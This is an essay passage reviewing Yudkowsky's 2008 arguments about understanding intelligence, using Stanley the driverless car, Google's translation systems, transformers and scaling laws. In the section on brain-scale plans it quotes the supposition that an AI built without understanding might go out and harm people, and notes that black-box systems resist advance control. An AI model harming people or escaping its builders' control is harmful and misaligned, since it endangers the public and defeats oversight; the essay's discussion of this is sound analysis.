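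The team used human driving to set the test's adjustable numbers, such as the height threshold. A person drove only over clear ground, and the software labelled the ground under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. The obstacle labels were often wrong but good enough. The software then changed one number at a time and kept each change that made the test match the labels better. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of ground beside the road marked as an obstacle hardly changed. The improvement comes from both the probabilistic test and the training, so it doesn't show how much either would have achieved alone.

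Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 m ahead, which was enough for about 40 km/h but not for the speed the team thought it needed. A camera could see much further, but the colour of a safe road changes with the light and the surface. The software therefore learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be safe, and looked for the same colours up to 70 m ahead. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, the software adapted in less than a second. Without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to a car from Carnegie Mellon University.

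### An asynchronous car

Stanley is a less clear example than Yudkowsky suggested. It had "no centralized master process". About thirty programs ran in parallel without synchronisation and published their results for other programs to use. By this description, Stanley was asynchronous, parallel and decentralised, like Brooks's walker.

Yudkowsky could say that this proves his point, because the team chose a specific replacement for synchrony, which was to stamp all data with the time and use those times to combine the measurements. When the laser data stalled during the race, the time stamps were wrong, imaginary obstacles appeared on the map, and Stanley swerved around them. But Stanley still won the race with an asynchronous design, so being asynchronous can't be what was wrong with subsumption. The more important difference is that Stanley kept maps and planned a path for the next few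 metres.

Even so, some of Stanley's software was close to a reflex. When the car hit a rut, the software slowed it and then let it speed up gradually. It didn't predict the first rut, but ruts often come in groups, so the car met the next ones at a lower speed. The team tuned the permitted jolt and the rate of recovery to match a person's driving on rough ground. They thought adapting the car's speed to the terrain was essential to its success.

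Yudkowsky recalled Thrun saying that the key was to combine uncertain information from many sensors in a common form. That describes well how the software estimated its position, but the software kept separate maps for the lasers and the camera, steered only by the laser map, and used the camera only to decide when to slow down. In their summary, Thrun and colleagues credit machine learning and extensive testing.

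### The robot in 137 lines

Yudkowsky's other evidence is CES, a programming language that Thrun had designed earlier. It extends C++ by letting a variable hold a probability distribution instead of a single number, and by letting a programmer leave gaps in the program and fill them by training on examples. Thrun wrote the program for a small mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and trained it in under two hours. He also reduced a program for working out a robot's position from 5,000 lines to 52.

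These figures match Thrun's own claim, in his 2000 robotics conference paper on CES, that the language may cut code about a hundredfold: 5,000 divided by 52 is 96. The robot also responded to gestures, so it did more than follow a corridor. But Thrun was testing his own language on tasks that suited it, and some of the saving comes from moving work into the language, where somebody had to do it once. He compared CES with ordinary programs, and nobody seems to have written the same mail robot with subsumption, so the figures show that CES was a good tool but not how much worse Brooks's would have been.

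One reader asked why the team hadn't written Stanley's software in CES, if CES was so good. The Stanley paper doesn't mention the language, but the ideas behind it lasted better, since Stanley relied on both probabilities and training. In *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, Thrun (2000) conjectured that robots do better if their programs track their own uncertainty and act on it. Stanley's win is evidence for the conjecture, though one race isn't enough to settle it.

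### Was subsumption a real design?

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was unfair to Brooks. One said that asynchronous communication is not mysterious, since a program can check for messages as people check their mailboxes, and that working robots prove there was a real architecture. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost any idea in AI work on a few examples, and that problems arise when someone tries to scale it up.

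The warning about scale is fair, but making it means accepting the first point. Brooks had specific rules for which program takes priority in a conflict and for the order in which to add behaviours, so he had chosen a material for the wagon, though perhaps not a very good one. Another reader added that Brooks was copying living things, which narrows the options a great deal.

A commenter called Shane said he had asked a robotics researcher who had led a winning German team in the robot-soccer world cup. The researcher told him that people liked subsumption because it was simple and worked very well, and that all the top teams he knew of were using it. This is second-hand and hard to check, but Yudkowsky took it seriously enough to say that his view might have to change. He suggested that subsumption might suit a Roomba better than a driverless car. That seems likely, because a vacuum cleaner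 can bump into a chair and turn around, while a car has to react to things before it touches them.

Stanley depended on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, and another complaint was that Yudkowsky had criticised this method elsewhere. His criticism was about using it to give a powerful AI its goals. He had no reason to object to using it to recognise a road, and he praised CES for including it.

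The commenter Yvain defended nonapples, arguing that if a bad idea is attractive enough to trap most people who look at a problem, telling them to avoid it can be most of the help they need. Yudkowsky called this a fair point. The argument applies quite well to Brooks, whose robots showed that a machine could cross rough ground without first building a complete map of it.

### The robot with twenty neurons

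The running robot that Yudkowsky admired in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" was a third kind. He had seen it in a presentation at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. The robot began by walking and learned to run in about a minute, while a support kept it from falling over in one direction. Its builders had based its twenty or so neurons on detailed study of biology, and each neuron had its own name and equation.

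Yudkowsky doesn't name the robot or its builders, and no identification is certain. One candidate is the two-legged robot in *Fast Biped Walking with A Sensor-driven Neuronal Controller and Real-time Online Learning*, by Geng, Porr and Wörgötter. It also had a small neural controller, learned while it was walking, and could move only forwards and backwards. But the paper was published in 2006 and the institute opened in 2002, so this robot is probably too late for an inaugural seminar. An earlier running robot from the company Iguana Robotics may be a better match. Its legs followed two artificial rhythm generators, which engineers could connect so that each inhibited the other and the legs alternated.

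Whichever robot it was, its builders could say what every neuron was for, which nobody can do for the much larger networks in later robots.

### Driverless cars and walking robots since Stanley

Developers now train neural networks to do much of what Thrun's team programmed by hand. Tesla has gone furthest in this direction. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. This design is called end-to-end because one network handles every step from camera images to driving commands. With version 12, a person still had to supervise the car.

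Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that Thrun had led, carries passengers without a driver and has kept more explicit structure. In 2024, its researchers published EMMA, an experimental end-to-end model that turned camera images directly into a planned path. They warned that it could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lasers or radar, and needed a lot of computation. In December 2025, Waymo described its main system as a large network that can be trained end to end but also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which the company uses to check its driving. The cars still carry lasers and radar and use detailed maps. Waymo's published methods for forecasting traffic still predict several possible paths for each nearby vehicle and assign a probability to each.

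Walking robots have changed in a way that is awkward for both Brooks and Yudkowsky. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, trained a network in simulation to control a four-legged robot using only measurements from its own body, without camera or laser data. When a step trapped one of its feet, the robot lifted the foot over the step. This was the same reflex Brooks had used, but the network learned it in training instead of having a programmer write it. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who gives up a central model has to restore the lost order by hand, but in this case training restored it.

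In 2022 Takahiro Miki, Lee and colleagues brought maps back by also giving the network a map of the ground's height. Such a map can be badly wrong in snow or tall grass, and Thrun and colleagues had admitted that Stanley couldn't tell tall grass from rocks. The new network learned when to rely on the map and when to rely on what it sensed through its legs. This is the same problem as weighting the satellite and wheel readings, except that no one specified the precisions in advance.

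Other researchers do more of the design themselves. In *Learning to walk and run*, Hurst describes applying machine learning within a structured control system for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and insists that machine learning is "not a black box". Some researchers also still use Brooks's decentralised approach. *Bio-inspired Distributed Neural Locomotion Controller (D-NLC) for Robust Locomotion and Emergent Behaviors* (2025) presents a walking robot modelled on the stick insect, in which local feedback adjusts a rhythm generator at each joint.

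These machines support the framing claim, since the successful ones combine trained networks with maps, planning and reflexes in many different proportions. The evidence for the probability claim is weaker than it was in 2005. A network that learns how far to trust its map may well be doing roughly what probability theory prescribes, but walking well doesn't prove it, and programmers no longer need to write the probabilities in. These robots weaken the understanding claim most, because engineers got them to walk well without knowing how the trained network does it. However, walking is a long way from general intelligence, and falls in simulation are harmless. Waymo is responsible for how its cars behave around people, and it has kept the parts that its engineers can check.

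## Google's translation system: from Bayes' rule to neural networks

Machine translation changed much as driverless cars did. Engineers used to combine separate probability models by hand, and now they train a single network. Translation is Yudkowsky's last practical example in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" At a conference the day before, someone had told him that Google's translator was a triumph for the chaotic side of AI, because the team had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of text even though no one on the team spoke it.

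Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he knew, the team used well-understood Bayesian algorithms. He said it mattered no more that they didn't know Arabic than that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess poorly. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was at the same conference, so Yudkowsky asked him. Norvig said the team had started with an actual Bayesian calculation, then taken a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky remarked that it probably wasn't the real calculation anyway, since it would have assumed independence where there was none. Norvig agreed, and added that "now we're just haggling over the price".

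That is the punchline of an old joke about someone who would sleep with a stranger for a million dollars but is insulted by an offer of ten dollars. A team that has already accepted one false assumption to get a working program can hardly object in principle to another. Yudkowsky concluded that the translator was neither logical nor connectionist AI, though he admitted he didn't know the system in detail.

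### Translating backwards

To translate a French sentence f into English, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest probability given f. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate e, so the program can ignore it and choose the e with the highest P(e) × P(f | e). The language model estimates P(e), the probability that someone would write e in English. The translation model estimates P(f | e), the probability that a translator would translate e as f.

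Translating French into English with a model of how English turns into French, plus a separate language model of English, lets the two models train on different data. The language model needs only English text, which is far more plentiful than translated text. The translation model also doesn't have to be accurate about English grammar, because the language model will assign a garbled sentence a low probability.

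The translation model trains on pairs of sentences, such as those from United Nations proceedings, but the pairs don't show which word matches which. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), a Google patent application, describes a standard way to estimate the matches and the word probabilities together. In the simplest form of this method, the program starts by treating all translations as equally likely. It splits each French word's credit among the English words in the paired sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities, adds up the credit to get new probabilities, and repeats.

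Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur":

| Round | P(la given "the") | P(maison given "house") |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

"La" gains probability because it appears with "the" in both pairs. As "the" accounts for more of "la", "house" has to account for more of "maison", and both probabilities approach 1. The patent's fuller version also includes probabilities for one word becoming two, changes in word order and stray words. None of this requires anyone to know French or Arabic.

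### The wrong exponent

Suppose the program has two candidates. A has a language-model probability of 0.02 and a translation-model probability of 0.10, and B has 0.05 and 0.03. Bayes' rule picks A, but a higher power of P(e) changes the result:

| Power of P(e) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.00028 | 0.00034 | B |
| 2 | 0.000040 | 0.000075 | B |

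The blog post *Monkeying with Bayes theorem* (2012) quotes a talk in which Norvig says that Google's engineers found by experiment that translations improved when they raised the first factor to the power of 1.5. He didn't think this proved Bayes wrong. According to a commenter on the post, Norvig explained that the team had more confidence in the language model, which had been trained on far more text.

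Other commenters blamed false assumptions of independence. In French, "premier" and "ministre" often come together, but a model that treats them as independent counts them as two pieces of evidence. If each favours one candidate by three to one, the model arrives at nine to one when the truth may be close to three to one. Raising P(e) to the power of 1.5 crudely corrects for this double counting. It ranks the candidates in the same order as raising P(f | e) to the power of two thirds, which shrinks nine to one to about four to one.

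A LessWrong post, *Better results by changing Bayes theorem*, compares Norvig's exponent with Yudkowsky's earlier promise that if Bayes systematically did worse than some alternative, "then Bayes has to go out the window". The exponent doesn't meet that condition, because the engineers had used bad probabilities in Bayes' rule. But this defence is a little too easy, because nobody will ever have the true probability of a sentence, and by that reasoning no translation system could count against the rule.

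### Weights and stupid backoff

Adjustments of this kind were older than Google's system. Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, pointed out that multiplying the two models gives the best choice only if both probabilities are the true ones, and that the trained models were poor approximations. They proposed a weighted sum instead:

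score(e) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + …

Each h is a feature of the candidate translation, and each λ is its weight. If the features are log P(e) and log P(f | e) and both weights are 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Norvig's exponent is equivalent to a weight of 1.5 on log P(e). But an engineer can add any other feature that seems useful, even one that isn't in the Bayesian formula.

Och and Ney tested this on German–English conversations about appointments, travel and hotels, with 58,073 sentences for training and 251 for testing. They measured quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares sequences of one to four words with human translations:

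| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Four basic features, equal weights | 43.9 |
| Trained weights | 49.7 |
| Plus a feature for sentence length | 54.1 |
| Plus a second language model | 55.0 |
| Plus a conventional dictionary | 55.2 |

Human judges also found the translations better, and the error score they gave fell from 35.9% to 28.8%. The length feature helped nearly as much as the trained weights. The basic score favours short sentences because each extra word multiplies it by another probability below 1, and the length feature compensated for this.

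The first row differs slightly from the score in Bayes' rule because Och and Ney had replaced P(f | e) with P(e | f). They admitted that this swap was hard to justify in theory, but it often worked about as well. The best weights didn't follow Norvig's pattern either, since the language model's weight dropped to 0.86 while the main phrase model's rose to 2.33. The right weights depended on the system, and people found them by training.

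Och and Ney gave the weights a basis in probability. They converted the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total for all candidates, then chose the weights that made the correct translations as probable as possible. This models P(e | f) without using Bayes' rule to split it. They also suggested tuning the weights directly to reduce translation errors, which doesn't require the weights to maximize any probability. Och moved to Google, and his patent application with Brants and colleagues describes tuning to a measure such as BLEU as typical practice.

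Google's language model departed further from probability theory. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes a model built by counting word sequences in up to two trillion words and punctuation marks. The model held up to 300 billion sequences. Even that much text doesn't contain every sequence a translator might need, so the model used a rule named "stupid backoff".

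Suppose "the red" occurs ten times in the text, six times before "car" and four times before "door". "Car" then scores 0.6 and "door" scores 0.4. "Wheelbarrow" never follows "the red", so the program drops "the" and checks how often "wheelbarrow" follows "red" alone. If it does so once in a thousand times, the program multiplies 0.001 by a penalty of 0.4, giving "wheelbarrow" a score of 0.0004. But the scores for "car" and "door" already add up to 1, so any score for another word takes the total above 1. The patent application by Brants and colleagues therefore calls the results "scores not probabilities". In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), researchers had to rescale such scores before they could measure how well the model predicted text.

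Kneser–Ney smoothing, the standard alternative to stupid backoff, lowers the probabilities of word sequences found in the training data so that it can assign some probability to other sequences. This requires more computation, and Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff approached Kneser–Ney's translation quality as the training data grew.

### Data or theory?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, drew a different lesson from translation than Yudkowsky had. They concluded from speech recognition and translation that memorisation is a good policy when there is a lot of training data. They contrasted physics, where short formulas explain a great deal, with English, whose grammar fills more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Language, they thought, might never have an elegant theory. In a short post about the article, Pereira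 (2009) wrote that researchers should "embrace complexity" and rely on data.

On this view, neither camp deserves the credit for Google's translator, and neither does Bayes' rule. Stupid backoff is good evidence for the view, because it nearly matched a more careful method once it had enough text, even though it breaks the laws of probability. But a Bayesian would expect something similar, because prior assumptions matter less as observations accumulate.

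More data also brought diminishing returns. In the tests by Brants and colleagues, each doubling of news text raised BLEU by about 0.5 points, and each doubling of general web text by about 0.15. At that rate, a thousand times as much web text would add about 1.5 points. Och and Ney had gained 5.8 points from the same sentences by retraining the weights, though scores from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

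Some translation systems already used neural networks in 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's essays. *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) reports a gain of more than two BLEU points from re-ranking candidate translations with neural language models, which represent words as points in a continuous space. The networks had a minor role, however. As late as 2014, *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* hypothesized that the choice of translation depended mostly on tables of word sequences, and that the network only decided between closely matched candidates.

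### One network instead of two models

In September 2016, Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues at Google described a system that dropped the two-part design. One network, the encoder, turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation a piece at a time. Each had eight layers. A third component, called attention, let the decoder draw on different parts of the source sentence for each piece it wrote. The system computed

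P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) × P(e₂ | e₁, f) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, f) × …

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the pieces of the translation. Training adjusted the weights by backpropagation so that human translations became more probable. If the decoder gives the three pieces of a correct translation probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole translation gets 0.36, and training tries to raise that number.

For the human evaluation, bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6:

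| | Old system | Neural system | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The new system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the old one and human translators. This doesn't mean it was nearly as good as a professional, because the raters saw only single sentences and couldn't notice when a pronoun or technical term changed from one sentence to the next. But the improvement was large, and Google switched its Chinese-to-English service to the new system that month.

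On a public English–French test with 36 million sentence pairs for training, one such network scored 38.95 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. The better design added about two points without Google's private data, which counts against the view that data is nearly everything.

### The transformer

The 2016 system still had to work through a sentence in order, which made training slow. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, a network that kept attention but dropped the step-by-step reading.

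The network has to connect "it" with "animal" in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". For each word, the transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the keys of the other words to get a score for each. If "animal" scores 2, "street" 1 and "tired" 0, and we leave out the other words, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. These come from exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total of the results, as Och and Ney had done with candidate translations. The network then mixes the three words' values in those proportions and adds the result to its representation of "it". Each layer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, and during training it can process all the words at once.

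The largest version of the Transformer took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 BLEU translating English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result.

Vaswani and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities, training the network to put slightly less than full probability on the correct word and to spread the rest over the whole vocabulary. They reported that this made its probabilities worse but its translations better. They also kept a correction for length, which divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by ((5 + length) / 6)^0.6. Suppose a five-word translation has a log probability of −4 and a ten-word one has −5. The first is almost three times as probable, but the corrected scores are −2.94 and −2.89, so the program picks the higher-scoring second translation.

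### Translation without a translator

Developers soon used transformers for general language models, which learned to translate because their training text happened to contain several languages. At first, specialised systems were better. Slator's *Large Language Model Machine Translation* reports that in November 2022 Google's researchers found that PaLM, a general model, translated impressively but still less well than the best specialised systems.

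Hoang, Khayrallah and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *On-the-Fly Fusion of Large Language Models and Machine Translation*, combined a translation network with a language model that was slightly worse at translating, and the translations improved. This pair could even outperform a combination of two stronger translation networks. The pair resembles the old design, in which a model trained on far more text corrected one trained on translations, although here both models received the source sentence.

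General-purpose models then took the lead. In the 2024 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation, human evaluators placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best systems for nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers chose harder texts for 2025 and had professional annotators mark errors in whole documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. In December 2025, Google began using Gemini in its translation service, partly to handle idioms and slang.

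Google followed in January 2026 with TranslateGemma, a set of smaller models adapted from general ones. On a test with 55 languages, the adaptation lowered the largest model's automatic error score from 4.04 to 3.09. That score may overstate the improvement, because the developers had used reinforcement learning to reward translations that related grading programs rated highly. Human evaluators mostly confirmed the improvement, but translations from Japanese into English got worse.

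### Did probability theory survive?

These systems no longer use the product P(e) × P(f | e), but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could say that nothing important was lost. Bayes' rule never required two separate models. Using two was a way to estimate P(e | f) when translated text was scarce, and a neural network estimates the same quantity directly. The formula for the 2016 network is also an exact law of probability, so it avoids the false independence assumption that Yudkowsky had complained about to Norvig.

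The usual training objective also rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies. Suppose translators render a word one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the translator's choice. A network that assigns 70% to the first rendering and 30% to the second has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that assigns 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.76. The average penalty is lowest at 70%. This doesn't settle whether networks trained this way also update their probabilities as Bayes' rule prescribes.

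The opposite reading is that probability theory stopped guiding the design. In the 1990s, engineers used it to derive the two-part system and work out what each part should compute. Later engineers adopted eight layers and attention because the translations improved, not because the theory required them. A bad network can have exactly the same training objective as a good one, so the objective explains very little of the success. The newest systems also train on rewards for good translations, and these rewards aren't probabilities.

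Translation programs normally examine only a few promising candidates. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne built a search that was certain to find the most probable translation. For more than half of the sentences in their test, a transformer gave its highest probability to an empty translation. The programs had worked partly because their usual search missed the most probable result.

Probability theory also has an answer to this. A program should pick the translation with the best expected quality, as a Bayesian would recommend if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an empty translation has a probability of 20% and eight good translations, which differ only in a word or two, have 10% each. The empty one is the most probable, but any of the eight is close to right 80% of the time. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 that much of the fault lay with picking the single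 most probable sentence. A commenter on *Monkeying with Bayes theorem* had made a similar point eight years earlier.

The first reading is right about what the networks learn to estimate, and the second is right about how people came to build them. The probability claim is still a standard for judging a translator, but it has a much smaller role than it had in 2008, when the formula also served as the program's design.

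The change does more to weaken Yudkowsky's comparison with Deep Blue. In 2008 the team didn't know Arabic, but they could say what every table in the program was for. In late 2016, Google's researchers trained one network to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, then found that it could also translate between Japanese and Korean, though it had seen no examples of that pair. They had to examine the network's internal numbers afterwards to look for an explanation.

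## The plan to run neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, posted on 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky criticised the hope of getting intelligence without understanding how it works. The post begins with an acquaintance who liked neural networks because nobody knows how they solve problems. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the networks work. Eight years later, Google's researchers had a network that could translate between Japanese and Korean before they could explain how it did so.

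The man then said that intelligence is too hard to understand, so people should find a way to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky objected that someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will have a hard time building an aircraft. He added that even if somebody did build an AI this way, they would have no grounds for expecting a good result: "For all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans."

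The claim about understanding has one part about building the machine and another about predicting what it will do. Events since 2008 have counted against the part about building much more than the part about predicting.

### Five plans

Yudkowsky lists five proposals that he says his readers may have heard:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs per second, raise the money for a supercomputer that performs as many, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
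2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts and let intelligence emerge from those.
4. Wait until scanners can record a human brain in enough detail to copy it part by part.
5. Gather an enormous amount of computing power and evolve an AI, since natural selection produced the brain.

Each plan lets people believe they can build AI without knowing exactly how intelligence works. Yudkowsky concedes that this is "not necessarily false". He writes that copying a brain and evolving an AI, "if pursued long enough and with enough resources, will eventually work", although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets.

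Yudkowsky doesn't extend this concession to the supercomputer plan, but he doesn't say that the plan will fail either. The omission makes sense because a copied brain would reproduce something known to be intelligent, and evolution has produced intelligence at least once, while a supercomputer that matches the brain's speed has only that speed in common with it. He compares such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock", and mentions an acquaintance who insists that AI will cost a quadrillion dollars.

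Yudkowsky also accuses the connectionists of avoiding a question they couldn't have answered about their own networks. They had listed the faults of symbolic AI for years, but never asked its researchers to explain, step by step, how all those deductions were supposed to produce intelligence.

One commenter replaced "intelligence" with "consciousness" throughout the argument and asked why the new version wasn't just as good. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a fair point to make to someone trying to build a conscious machine. Jed Harris asked him to look at current research instead of old slogans. Yudkowsky said he liked statistical learning because its researchers can often "say, in an abstract sense, what kind of regularity the algorithm assumes and exploits". Describing that regularity is a much lower standard than explaining thought step by step, and the builders of today's networks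 could meet it at least partly.

Language models ended up using parts of three of the plans. Their developers bought enormous computers, used the Internet as a source of text, and got much common-sense knowledge from that text without entering it as facts. Copying a brain has gone more slowly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

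### A mass of details

Robin Hanson thought the essay expected too much from insight. He commented that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that people master them by mastering the details. He said anyone who relies on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights occur, and he didn't find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

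Hanson opposed the supercomputer plan, though. In a post from the day before, which he and Yudkowsky reprint next to the essay, he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. He thought an AI would also need a lot of good content, and that its builders would have to find a way for it to inherit much of what people already know. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby wasn't an example of raw data and a good architecture. He imagined an AI starting with even less built in than a baby has, but he thought its builders couldn't leave out "Bayes' Rule, or causal graphs, or modus ponens". Modus ponens is the step from "if human, then mortal" and "human" to "mortal".

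Hanson was right that the content had to come from people, since language models get theirs from human writing. But he didn't foresee that training on raw text alone would transfer so much of it. Yudkowsky's list looks worse, because nobody programs causal graphs or modus ponens into a transformer. In his defence, he explained that by Bayes' rule he meant a way of responding to evidence rather than a written formula, and training could produce that behaviour without anyone programming it.

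Two members of Yudkowsky's institute and a visiting fellow turned the disagreement into forecasts. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special tricks. They said what to expect in each case:

| | Simple principles | A collection of tricks |
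|---|---|---|
| Arrival of human-level AI | A conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradual progress |
| Help from neuroscience | Shows why the brain works before anyone can copy one | Supplies methods to borrow from the brain |
| Safety | Designs may be transparent enough to demonstrate that they are safe | Black boxes, too complicated for proofs or advance control |

They leaned weakly towards simple principles. Larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence, among people and across species, and complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. They also pointed out that a learning program of under 100 lines can eventually match any other computable predictor, given infinite computing power and data.

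The right-hand column better describes the years since then. Progress has been rapid but mostly continuous, and the best systems are black boxes. (Borrowing from the brain has mattered less than expected, since the transformer's design draws little on neuroscience.) This record seems to be evidence against a compact theory of intelligence.

But Salamon and colleagues also reasoned that if intelligence is simple at bottom, evolution should be able to make an animal smarter by adding more copies of structures it already has. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, copying won't help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the second half. Neural networks do get better when developers add more of the same layers. By that test, this is evidence for simple principles, even though the paper lists the gradual addition of hardware as a sign of the opposite.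 One way to reconcile the two is that the method of learning can be simple while the things it learns are not.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took roughly this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and then got in the way. Methods that could use ever more computation overtook those programs. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through huge numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had wanted programs to understand the game as people do. The same thing happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

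Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that keep improving as computers become more powerful. He called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wanted programmers to write methods that can discover this complexity instead of writing it in themselves. If Hanson was right about the mass of details, Sutton's approach would have a machine master them.

Rodney Brooks, whose robots Yudkowsky had criticised, replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks did not have to learn to do this. That is true, and people also invented attention, but it is a very general method that nobody designed around grammar or chess. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models were a doubtful example of his lesson because they take in so much human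 knowledge.

Sutton's lesson still sets a stricter condition than the supercomputer plan, because the method must keep improving with more computation. He claimed that only some methods do this, not that a big enough machine would make any algorithm intelligent. In 2008 nobody had good evidence that neural networks were one of those methods.

### Scaling laws

That evidence came from experiments on how well language models predict text. Researchers measure a model's loss, the same logarithmic penalty as in translation, averaged over the tokens (words or parts of words) of a test text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text or the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Details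 such as the number of layers made little difference within wide limits.

The curve also flattens. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by only about 11%. They recommended spending most of any increase in computation on a bigger network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites exponents from their paper which imply that a developer with ten times the computation should make the network 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

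In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this balance was wrong, and that the network and the text should grow at about the same rate. They summarised their results in one formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited network and limited text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, an approximation that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also uses. For each token, each weight needs about two operations to make the prediction and another four to work out the correction.

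DeepMind had already built a model called Gopher. Hoffmann's team spent about as much computation on Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size but trained on almost five times as much text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
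| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The improvement raises the typical probability a model assigns to the right token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, but Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions in a broad, exam-style test correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, so its exact values are less reliable than its shape.

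A scaling law gives researchers real knowledge that alchemists lacked, because it lets them predict a larger model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of its computation. But the law doesn't explain how the network makes its predictions, or predict which abilities will appear at which loss. OpenAI reported that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict.

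### What the networks can do in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. By METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, this length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than that.

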